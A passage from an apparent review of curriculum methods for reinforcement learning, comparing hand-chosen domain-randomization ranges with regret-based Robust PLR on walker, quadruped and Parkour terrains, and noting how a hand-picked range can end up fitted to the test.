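The difficulty of choosing a range depends on the task. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* argues that an order from easy to hard is often straightforward to specify. One can raise a parameter in small steps, add obstacles, or rank levels by a measured feature. This is clearly true for the walker, since a low stump is easier than a tall one. But the order doesn't determine where the range should end. Romac and colleagues consider such knowledge laborious to acquire because researchers have to gather it again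 for each new task and student. The quadruped results support this view, since limits that suited W01-TEK were far too hard for Spot.

Some tasks have no obvious order of difficulty. In Romac and colleagues' Parkour environment, a fixed neural network turns three numbers into the shape of the ground and ceiling, and changing one of the numbers can make the difficulty jump. Without a sensible place to start, ADR did worse than uniform sampling. The team still had to choose a range for the three numbers. They looked for limits that included feasible terrain, and settled on a range with less than 1% of the volume of their widest one. Even then, no method taught a climbing body to master more than 1% of its test courses. The team did train capable climbers, which none of the curricula had done, by manually restricting the terrain to part of the range.

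A range chosen by hand may end up fitted to the test. Capping the walker's stumps at 2 is a useful experiment, but someone who did not know the test terrains would have had no reason to pick that number. A range can also be too narrow, as the 25-block mazes were for domain randomization.

A fairer comparison would tune DR's range on separate validation terrain, with about as many attempts as the regret-based method gets for its own settings. Trying 12 ranges, to match the 2022 search for Robust PLR's settings, would take about 720 hours. If DR then matched Robust PLR, using regret would save those hours of tuning but would not produce a better walker.
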